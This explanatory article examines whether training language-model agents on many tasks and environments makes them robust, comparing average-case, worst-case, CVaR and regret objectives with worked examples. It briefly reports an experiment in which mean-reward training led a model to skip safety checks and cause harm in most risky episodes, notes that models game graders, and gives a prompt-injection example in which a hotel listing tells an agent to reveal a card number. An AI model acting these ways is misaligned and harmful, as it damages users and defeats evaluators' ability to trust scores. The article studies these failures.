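# Training language-model agents on many tasks and environments: does breadth make them robust?

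## Tasks, environments and two kinds of robustness

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, and increasingly to train agents, models that search the web, run code and call other software over many steps. The range of training material has widened quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced its reinforcement-learning method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with about 144,000 maths questions. By *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it was also training on web search, software repair and more than 1,800 synthetic settings.

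DeepSeek justified the variety by calling a diverse set of tasks "crucial for enhancing model robustness". Yet the algorithm it used maximises average reward, which can rise while the model's results in its weakest setting stay flat or get worse. Does training on many tasks and settings help a model in its weakest setting and under conditions it has never met, or does it only raise the average?

The difference matters once a model can delete files. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained three small open models on ordinary requests in which a hidden fact occasionally made the obvious action harmful. Checking first almost always prevented the harm but slightly lowered the reward every time. On CAPE-Bench, a benchmark where the harmful version makes up 10% of episodes in use, training the model Qwen3-8B on mean reward raised its completion rate in the safe episodes from 64.8% to 85.9%,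 but also raised the rate of harm in the risky episodes from 31.2% to 86.3%. The researchers chose the penalty for checking and the frequency of the hazard, so these figures show how training on mean reward can go wrong but are little evidence of how often it does so in commercial products.

### A maths problem and a travel itinerary

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares that answer with the known answer, 47, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Earlier training on human preferences used a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The new method replaces that model with a simple check.

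A tool-using problem has the same structure but more parts. In one example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant bills must total less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The model calls functions that list a city's hotels, look up a restaurant or return the weather. It reads each result, decides what to call next, and finally submits a plan, which a Python function checks against the constraints. Such problems are convenient for training because finding a plan that fits takes a long search, while checking one is quick.

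The itinerary request is a task, a single problem with its own goal and constraints. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, including the rules, the tools, what the model observes after each call, and the reward. Many tasks can share one environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formalises the environment as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent receives observations but never sees the full state. The hidden hazards in Dong and colleagues' experiment were in the part of the state the agent could not see. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

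The verifier decides whether a rollout succeeded. It can be a deterministic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a suite of software tests. For open-ended work, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes using a language model to judge the response against a rubric. Sources differ somewhat on how far to trust verifiers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes deterministic checks as reliable and not directly manipulable by the model. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that models find ways to game graders and that preventing this takes repeated work on both environments and tasks. High scores across many environments are evidence of robustness only if the verifier in each one is reliable.

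The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It sets the format of tool calls, passes results back and manages what stays in the model's context. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together. DeepSeek-V3.2's context rules, for example, discard the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives but keep it when only tool results arrive. Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, deliver tool results as user messages, so the model can lose its earlier reasoning partway through a task.

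A training mixture is the set of tasks and environments a developer trains an agent on, and the share of training each one gets. Its breadth is the number and variety of those tasks and environments.

### More attempts, more tasks, more environments

Developers can enlarge a training mixture in quite different ways and describe all of them as scaling environments. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper, sort the practice by what the developer adds:

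- Trajectory scaling adds rollouts, or better ones, on much the same tasks under the same rules. In the travel example, the model plans the Hangzhou trip a thousand times.
- Task scaling adds goals, constraints and starting points while the rules stay fixed. The model plans trips from other cities, on other budgets, with the same functions.
- Environment scaling adds new rules: different tools, different consequences of an action, different observations or different feedback. The model might now have to reserve each hotel before it can see restaurants nearby, or work in a hospital's scheduling system.

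Zhang and colleagues argue that only environment scaling trains an agent to work out unfamiliar rules, and that the other two mainly build skill within one set of rules. They concede that adding tasks may provide most of the practical benefit when a product runs against a single stable interface.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a measure of whether two environments differ. Agents from a chosen class interact with both environments for a fixed number of steps, and the measure is the largest gap any of them can produce between the two distributions of everything the agent does and observes. If the gap is zero, the environments are the same to those agents, even if their code differs. A nonzero gap, however, doesn't show that the rules differ. A web shop with new product names and unchanged mechanics would produce a gap because its pages read differently, but Zhang and colleagues treat such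 a change as new content within the same rules. The number of environments is therefore a rough guide to breadth.

### What the training rewards

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced and that DeepSeek still used for V3.2. For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, and the verifier scores them. Older methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO uses the group's own average instead. If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

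$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the model. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. (DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.) If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. These zero-gradient prompts come from tasks the model has mastered and from tasks that are far too hard for it.

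GRPO determines how the model learns from a single prompt. How the results on different prompts add up is a separate matter. Let a training mixture contain $K$ environments, and let $J_k(\theta)$ be the expected reward in environment $k$ of a model with weights $\theta$. The average-case objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta)$$

and the worst-case objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{k} \; J_k(\theta)$$

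*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sets out both forms for families of reasoning problems and calls each family a task. Each $J_k$ there includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the mixture gives environments unequal shares, those shares replace $1/K$ in the average.

Suppose one model scores 0.95 in nine environments and 0.15 in a tenth, an average of 0.87, while another scores 0.85 in all ten. The first model ranks higher under the average-case objective but lower under the worst-case objective. Ramesh and colleagues object to averaging because strong gains on some problems can compensate for serious underperformance on others, with no separate penalty for the underperformance.

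Adding environments does not change whether the training objective is average-case or worst-case. Zhang and colleagues want many more environments, but they still write the goal of training as an expectation over them, which is an average-case objective. A developer could use a worst-case objective with only five environments.

Two intermediate tools come up often. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, in practice by shifting weight towards that group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied it to image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean result over the worst fraction α of cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this definition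 to a model's responses to a prompt. CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and becomes the worst case as α approaches zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this limit to relate CVaR to training against attacks.

Whether a robust objective targets the bad cases depends on where they are. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the harm occurred within each environment, in the one episode in ten that had a hidden hazard. Group DRO across environments would not single out those episodes unless someone had labelled them as a separate group. CVaR over rollouts needs no such label, but the bad outcome must appear among the rollouts and the verifier must score it as bad.

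### What changes after training

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model is trained in and the conditions it is used in. Deployed models face several kinds of shift, and training on many tasks and environments may not help equally with all of them.

| Shift | What is different in use | In the travel environment |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | The problems, under familiar rules | A trip from a city that never came up in training |
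| New mixture weights | The proportions of familiar kinds of problem | Luxury trips, rare in training, make up half of all requests |
| New tools or rules | The interface, the effects of actions or the feedback | Every hotel search now places a paid hold on a room |
| Noise | Faults and harmless variation | A search times out, or a user words the request oddly |
| Deliberate attack | Inputs that someone designed to cause failure | A hotel's description contains an instruction to reveal the user's card number |

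A natural measure of a change in mixture weights is the density ratio, which is how many times more often a case occurs in use than in training. If luxury trips make up 5% of training and 50% of use, their density ratio is 10. A tool that never appeared in training has no finite ratio.

Some changes can reasonably be classed as either noise or new rules. Zhang and colleagues would treat a change to the tool interface as a change to the environment. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count a renamed parameter as a perturbation that preserves meaning, like reordered data fields or new date formats, and expect a robust agent to handle it. But an agent that has memorised the old name may fail the task after even this small change.

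Attacks differ from noise because an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage, which random variation may never produce. Rabanser and colleagues mention prompt injection, the trick with the hotel description, as a known way for agents to fail, but they test only natural variation and accidental faults. A good score on tests like theirs is no evidence that an agent can resist attacks.

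### Three things "robust" can mean

A claim that an agent is robust often means that it scores high on average in held-out environments, which the developer uses only for testing. DeepSeek, for example, took V3.2's gains on several tool-use benchmarks as evidence that its reasoning strategies generalize, because the model had not seen those benchmarks' environments or tools during reinforcement learning. Most studies, however, test agents on tasks and interfaces similar to those used in training, according to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026).

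A high minimum score is a stronger claim than a high average. On τ²-bench, a test built around simulated customers, DeepSeek reported an overall score of 80.3 for V3.2. That figure averages 96.2 for telecoms, 81.1 for retail and 63.8 for airlines, so the minimum is the airline score. Researchers who train one model on several kinds of task call this minimum the worst-task accuracy. It can be low simply because one category is harder than the others, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to understate true performance. It also depends on how finely the tester divides the cases.

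Work on distribution shift in image and text classification has tended to use both measures, for different problems. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, usually measures average error when the test domains are new, such as photographs from hospitals outside the training set. When the domains are familiar and only their proportions change, it usually measures the maximum error across domains. So two researchers can both report the robustness of the same model but use different statistics to answer different questions.

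The remaining claim is that the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time, even when nothing has changed. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at a task has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Pass@k suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, while pass^k matters to a customer who wants a refund.

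Consistency alone has little value, however, because an agent can fail consistently. In Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, a task that the agent solves with probability p contributes (2p − 1)², which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when the agent always solves the task or always fails it. A high minimum success rate across environments doesn't guarantee consistency either. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task in every environment has a high average and a high minimum, but it would complete eight independent runs of a task without a failure only 43% of the time.

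## Theory: what averaging over many environments guarantees

Suppose a training mixture has 20 environments with equal shares, and there are two policies, or rules a model uses to choose its actions. Policy A solves 95% of tasks in 19 environments and 5% in the last one, for a mean of 90.5%. Policy B solves 85% in each of the 20. A is better under the average-case objective, but B is better under the worst-case objective.

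Which policy is better for users depends on the share $w$ of their tasks that falls in A's weak environment. A solves $0.95 - 0.90w$ of all tasks, which equals B's 85% when $w$ is one-ninth, or about 11%. The weak environment made up 5% of training, so B does better once the density ratio there exceeds about 2.2. Ordinary use can easily go beyond that, as when an airline deploys an agent for its own bookings and nearly all of its tasks may fall in an environment that made up 5% of training.

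### How much a change in proportions can hurt

Suppose that only the proportions change, and the policy's failure rate within each environment stays the same. Let $p_k$ be the share of environment $k$ in training, $q_k$ its share in use, $f_k$ the policy's failure rate there, and $R$ the largest of the density ratios $q_k/p_k$. Then

$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_k q_k f_k = \sum_k p_k \, \frac{q_k}{p_k} \, f_k \;\le\; R \sum_k p_k f_k = R \, F_{\text{train}}$$

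Failure in use is at most training failure times the largest density ratio. The derivation needs only that failure rates are never negative.

A fails on 9.5% of training tasks, so a shift that at most doubles any environment's share can raise its failure rate to at most 19%. The actual rate is 14%, because the weak environment's larger share replaces other tasks, some of which A also fails. A policy's failure rate reaches this bound only if all its failures are in the cases whose share grows by the largest factor. If shares can grow by more than a factor of about 10.5, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits A's failure rate.

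Adding environments extends this bound to new conditions, but it weakens the guarantee for each environment unless average failure falls as fast as the number of environments rises. In an equal mixture of $K$ environments, a user who works in only one has a density ratio of $K$, so the bound allows that user's failure rate to be up to $K$ times the average. To guarantee less than 10% failure in any single environment, the average failure rate must be below 0.5% with 20 environments and below 0.005% with 2,000.

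### The worst fraction of environments

Optimizing CVaR, the mean result over the worst fraction α of cases, is the same as protecting against shifts of a limited size. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) write CVaR at level α as the worst mean loss over all distributions whose density ratio to the training distribution is at most 1/α. An adversary who can multiply the share of any case by up to 1/α does the most damage by multiplying the shares of the worst cases by the full amount until they add up to one, which takes exactly the worst fraction α of cases.

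With 20 equal environments and α = 0.1, the adversary can raise an environment's weight at most tenfold, to half of the total. It gives half to each of A's two worst environments, and A's success rate falls to 50%. At α = 0.05 the adversary can put all the weight on the weak environment, and CVaR becomes the ordinary worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) also describes CVaR as the worst plain average over any $n$ of $m$equally weighted cases, but its α for the worst tenth is 0.9 rather than 0.1.

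| Weak environment's share of use | Largest density ratio, 1/α | A's failure rate | Ceiling from the bound | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 2 | 14% | 19% | 15% |
| 11.1% | 2.2 | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| 25% | 5 | 27.5% | 47.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 95% | 15% |
| 100% | 20 | 95% | none | 15% |

A's failure rate in each row is also its mean failure over the worst fraction α of environments. A therefore ranks first by CVaR when α is above 0.45, and B ranks first when it is below. The bound also applies here, so mean failure over the worst fraction α is at most the overall average failure divided by α. A developer who only maximises average performance therefore gets some worst-case protection, but only against mild shifts.

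Choosing how small to make α requires judging which shifts to expect. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the same dilemma for a different kind of shift, where the effects of actions may differ from a simulator's by up to a set budget. A small budget gives high performance in the simulator but weak robustness, while a large one can destabilise training and produce overly cautious policies.

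The choice of what counts as a case matters just as much. If a developer computes CVaR over single pass-or-fail attempts and ignores which environment they came from, the worst fraction α includes as many failures as fit. Its failure rate is therefore the overall rate divided by α, capped at 100%. At α = 0.2 that is 47.5% for A and 75% for B, so A ranks first again. With pass-or-fail rewards, CVaR over single attempts can never reverse the ranking by averages. For CVaR to favour B, the developer has to group the attempts by environment first. Finer rewards, such as a large penalty for a harmful action, can also change the ranking.

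An average also limits how many bad environments there can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of environments in which a policy fails at least a fraction $t$ of the time is at most its average failure rate divided by $t$. A's average failure rate is 9.5%, so it can fail half or more of the tasks in at most 19% of environments, which means at most three of the 20. It actually does so in one. The inequality would rule out all such environments only if the average were below 2.5%. With 2,000 equally weighted environments, the same 9.5% would allow up to 380 of them, and the inequality does not identify which.

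### What a clean test on new environments can show

A held-out test gives evidence about environments that were not in the training mixture. Suppose that a model fails an environment if it solves fewer than half of the tasks there. If it would fail a share $p$ of the environments in use, the chance that it passes all $n$ held-out environments is $(1-p)^n$. When it does pass them all, setting this chance to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for $p$, which is about $3/n$.

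Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero observed events cannot show that a drug is harmless. An agent that succeeds in all 50 held-out environments could still fail in up to about 6% of environments. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 environments without a failure. If one environment in twenty is like A's weak one, a test on ten random environments misses the problem 60% of the time, and a test on 50 misses it about 8% of the time.

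The number $n$ counts environments, not tasks. Running a thousand tasks in one environment gives a precise estimate of the success rate there but little information about other environments. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as age groups. The guarantee is weaker for small subgroups. If only five of the 50 held-out environments are hospital systems, seeing no failures in those five is consistent with failure in as many as 45% of hospital systems.

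All of this assumes that the held-out environments are drawn independently and at random from the environments where the model will be used. Agent benchmarks rarely come close to this, because their builders pick environments that are practical to simulate and grade. Environments from one generator also probably omit the same situations, so 50 of them may provide far less evidence than 50 independent draws.

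### When the two objectives choose the same model

A policy that adapts to its environment can do better than either A or B. Suppose that hotel searches are free in 19 travel environments, but every search in the twentieth places a paid hold on a room. A searches widely everywhere, and B searches sparingly everywhere. A model that recognised the twentieth environment could search sparingly there and widely elsewhere. It would solve 95% of tasks in the first 19 environments and 85% in the last, for a mean of 94.5% and a minimum of 85%. Its mean and minimum are both higher than A's, and it has the same minimum as B with a much higher mean.

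More generally, if one policy is the best available in every environment, no other policy can have a higher average or a higher minimum, so it is optimal under both objectives. Averaging is then the stricter objective, because a policy that maximises the average must be the best in every environment with a positive share. A policy that maximises the minimum can be mediocre in the easy environments, as long as it scores no lower there than in the hardest one. Language models are often well placed to approximate a policy that is best everywhere, because the prompt and tool descriptions usually show which environment they are in.

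The objectives favour different policies when the agent cannot reach a policy that is best on every task. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) points out that an agent may be unable to reach its targets on all tasks at once because the model is too small or because the tasks make conflicting demands. It adds that an equal number of attempts per task gives easy tasks more practice than they need and hard tasks too little. A limited training budget can therefore produce something like policy A even when the network could represent the better policy. The normalisation in GRPO further changes how much hard tasks count.

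Conflicting demands do little damage if the model is large enough and its input shows which demand applies. If the input hides the difference, the conflict is unavoidable. For example, if the search tool in the twentieth environment looks the same as the others and its description does not mention the hold, no policy can start out with the right behaviour in all 20 environments. The model can still adapt if the first charge shows up in the account and it checks there. Whether training rewards this check depends on how often the hold occurs and how much it costs.

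### When the worst environment is simply hard

Maximising the minimum has its own weakness, because a small gain in the worst environment can outweigh large losses everywhere else. Suppose a broken booking tool in the example now makes most tasks in the twentieth environment impossible, so that no policy can solve more than 10% of them. Policy A still solves 5% there and 95% elsewhere, while policy C solves 10% there and 60% elsewhere. The worst-case objective ranks C first, although C scores 35 points lower in 19 environments and only five points higher in one.

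Minimax regret corrects for this. Regret is the gap between the best result that any available policy could get in an environment and the result that this policy gets, and the objective is to make the largest gap as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_k \; \left[ \max_{\theta'} J_k(\theta') - J_k(\theta) \right]$$

If 95% is the best possible result in the other 19 environments, A's largest regret is five points and C's is 35, so minimax regret selects A. In the original example, where 85% was attainable in the twentieth environment, A's largest regret is 80 points and B's is ten, so minimax regret and the worst-case objective both select B.

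Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small example to prove that minimising the worst loss and minimising the worst regret can select different estimates. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1. A learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of the mean for both, and its loss is the expected squared error. The estimate 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 on the constant and 0.29 on the coin, while 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, because the coin's noise gives it the larger loss under either estimate. Compared with 0.3, that choice lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21, so minimising the worst regret selects 0.3.

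Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which minimax regret does worse. One candidate is perfect on the first distribution but useless on the second, so it sets an unrealistic standard for the first. A second candidate has a loss of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second. A third has a loss just above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Minimax regret selects the second candidate because it is slightly better than the third on the first distribution. Agarwal and Zhang say the third is arguably the right choice, since its worst-case loss is lower.

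Regret is also harder to measure, because it requires knowing the best attainable result. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains that Agarwal and Zhang's method estimates this by fitting a separate model to each distribution, which would take a lot of compute if the distributions were 2,000 agent environments. Corrado and colleagues use an estimate that takes less compute, the highest return the agent has reached so far on the task. They acknowledge that this can be too low if the agent is stuck. A regret objective based on that low estimate would then give little weight to an environment that looks impossible but that the model may simply not have learned yet.

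### Features that never varied in training

Suppose that all 20 travel environments list prices in yuan. One policy reads the currency label before comparing a price with the budget, while a second ignores the label and treats every price as yuan. The two earn identical rewards on every training task, so they have the same average, minimum, regret and CVaR at every level. Any objective that depends only on those rewards therefore scores the two policies equally, even though the second could fail every time on a site that lists prices in dollars.

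The density-ratio bound does not cover cases that never appear in training, because their density ratio is not finite. Agarwal and Zhang explicitly require every test distribution to be a reweighting of the training distribution. Even then, the sampling error in their guarantee is proportional to $R/\sqrt{n}$, where $R$ is the largest density ratio allowed and $n$ is the number of training samples, so tripling $R$ requires nine times as much data to keep the same error.

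This is the clearest theoretical argument for breadth. Adding a single environment with dollar prices makes the ratio finite and gives the two policies different rewards. But the benefit comes from varying the right feature, in this case the currency, so adding another thousand environments in yuan would not help. A language model may read currency labels even without the dollar environment, because of its earlier training on text. That is a good reason to expect generalisation, but it depends on the particular model, and only an experiment can confirm it.

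### Generalisation as hidden uncertainty

The bounds so far apply to a given policy. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, ask which policy an agent should learn if it has seen only some of the situations it will face. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reinforcement learning trains it to use the map. In new zoos, looking through the windows is better unless the robot reads more than 95% of the maps correctly.

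The map contains all the information the robot needs. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to read a new one. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observable decision process, which they call the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge). It starts from a prior probability distribution over possible environments. The training experience rules some out and makes others more or less likely, which gives a posterior distribution. Each episode then draws one environment from the posterior and does not tell the agent which. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its average return over the posterior:

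$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test return of } \pi] = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[ J_M(\pi) \right]$$

Here $D$ is the training experience and $M$ is an environment compatible with it. This is still an average, but over every environment compatible with $D$. An ordinary average over the training environments leaves out the uncertainty about what the environment is.

In their image-labelling experiment, an agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its label until it is right. It loses one point for each wrong guess and has at most 20 steps. After training on 10,000 images, an agent using a standard method called DQN gave the same label at every step, so when its first guess on an unfamiliar image was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out. Variants that guessed at random after a first mistake, or tried the labels in order of probability, performed equally well in training and better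 on the test images. If an agent gives one label a probability of 80% and a second label 20%, repeating the first guess leads to four wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.2 if the agent tries the second label after a mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. For example, if an action earns 1 point in 99% of environments and loses 199 points in the rest, always taking it earns an average of −1 per step, which is worse than acting at random or doing nothing. An average with the right weights reveals this danger only because the loss is so large. If a verifier gives 1 for success and 0 for any failure, an environment with a 1% share can lower the average by at most 0.01, however much damage the failure would cause in use.

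The theory's claim that agents need to adapt fits broad training of language-model agents well. An agent's context retains its failed calls and the error messages, so it can change its approach within an episode, unlike the memoryless agents in some of the proofs. If it meets a steady supply of new tasks during training, it cannot memorise the answers, and strategies such as checking and retrying should earn rewards. Repeated passes over a small set of tasks would remove the pressure to learn such strategies. Breadth can also help by narrowing the posterior, which is why Ghosh and colleagues say that the robot does learn to read maps if it trains in enough zoos.

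The assumption that the real environment is drawn from the prior fits less well, because a developer's synthetic environments may not resemble the systems that customers connect. The guarantee also applies to the expected return and doesn't set a minimum. Ghosh and colleagues tested an approximation of their approach that they describe as crude and possibly hard to scale up. It trains four linked policies on overlapping samples of game levels. After training on 200 levels, it beat a standard method on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth.

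### Does robustness require a causal model?

Other theoretical work shows what an agent must have learned if it is robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent keeps its regret low under a large set of changes to its environment, its policy must contain an approximate causal model. Such a model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly, and predicts the effects of interventions. The changes they consider are local interventions, which fix, shift or otherwise transform a variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of these.

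The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent must choose between a normal train ticket and a flexible one that costs 20 yuan more, and a cancellation costs anyone with a normal ticket 100 yuan. Trains are cancelled only in storms. We tell the agent that storms will occur with probability $m$, and raise $m$ from zero. If an optimal agent switches to the flexible ticket at $m = 0.25$, it must estimate an 80% chance that a storm cancels the train, because 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20. With enough such questions, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the whole causal graph behind the reward in almost all environments of the type they study. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed probabilities are approximate, and their error grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that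 an agent with a good causal model has enough information to act well under such changes.

The theorem starts from an agent that is already robust, so it does not show that broad training produces causal understanding and therefore robustness. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent still cannot learn one if its training data do not determine it. For example, data in which two variables always move together may fit either direction of cause and effect. Environments that change one of the variables separately can show which direction is right, which is again a reason to favour variety in the right features over the number of environments.

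The premises are also demanding. Regret must be low under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, whereas developers report success rates on a finite list of environments. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, but this does not weaken the result, because anything an agent needs to handle known changes it also needs to handle unknown ones. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, whereas a software agent edits files and spends money. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but have not proved it.

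Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to have effects. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as $n$ successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. They show how to extract from its policy an estimate of every transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

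$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For goals of 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance. For an event with a 1% chance it is at most 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues therefore note that a competent but imperfect agent need not have learned about rare transitions. One example would be a hidden hazard that makes a routine command destructive one time in a hundred. The theorem also requires that the agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other. Permanently deleting a file would break the second condition.

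Both results rest on the worst-case premise that the agent is competent on every goal or shift in the set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces this premise with low average regret, and also covers agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. If its average regret is low, it must usually bet correctly when the odds clearly favor one side, and its memory must usually distinguish histories that call for opposite bets. The average-regret premise is much closer to how developers train and test agents, but the result applies only to distinctions that the tasks test.

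In Nayebi's bounds, too, a low average regret may guarantee nothing about a small part of the mixture. Suppose the average regret is 2%, and consider pairs of histories for which the correct bets are opposite and each wins at least 75% of the time. Over the whole mixture, the agent can confuse such pairs in at most 6% of cases. For a group of tests that makes up 5% of the mixture, the bound is 20 times as high, or 120%, so it rules out nothing.

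## How the training algorithm, filters and curricula weight hard tasks

The bounds for an average assume that training maximises the mean success rate over the mixture, but most language-model training does this only approximately. Depending on the advantage formula, training may instead maximise the mean of some function of the success rates. Prompts with zero gradient contribute nothing to the update, and filters and samplers determine which tasks the model attempts. These choices can shift weight towards or away from the tasks where the model does worst.

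### The objective implied by GRPO

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out which quantity several common algorithms increase. Take a single prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, with a reward $r$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a very large group of rollouts, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$, the average GRPO update for this prompt is

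$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The two sides are equal because $r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ averages to the gradient of $p$, while $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ alone averages to zero. Since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts.

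A small improvement in $p$ therefore counts five times as much at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%, although at 99% the model has little left to learn. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when nearly all rewards were the same, as on easy data. When rewards varied more, training performed similarly with and without the division.

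Without the division, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, every prompt has a weight of 1 and the implied objective is the plain mean of $p$. This is approximate in practice because DeepSeek's loss also limits the size of updates, penalises drift from a reference model and excludes some failed rollouts that the current model has become much less likely to produce.

Maximising the average of $\log p$ favours hard prompts more strongly, because it weights each prompt by $1/p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates this objective by dividing the advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, and the approximation improves with more rollouts. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. The method matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets, and models trained with it found at least one correct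 answer to more of the training problems.

The choice of function can change which policy ranks first. In the earlier example, policy A solves 95% of tasks in 19 environments and 5% in the twentieth, while policy B solves 85% in every environment. If all prompts within an environment are equally hard, the plain mean ranks A first, and so does the arcsine objective, by 2.58 to 2.35. The logarithmic objective ranks B first, by −0.163 to −0.199. But because the logarithmic objective is still an average, it would also rank A first if A solved 11% of tasks in its weak environment, even though A's lowest solve rate would be 74 percentage points below B's.

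Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain mean. Like the choice between average-case and worst-case objectives, this choice matters only if no reachable policy is best on every prompt, or if training stops before reaching one that is.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) simulated how the division affects learning speed, using 6,000 prompts whose starting success rates came from a real maths dataset. After 150 steps, the mean success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so the simulation left out the interference between prompts that can occur in a language model.

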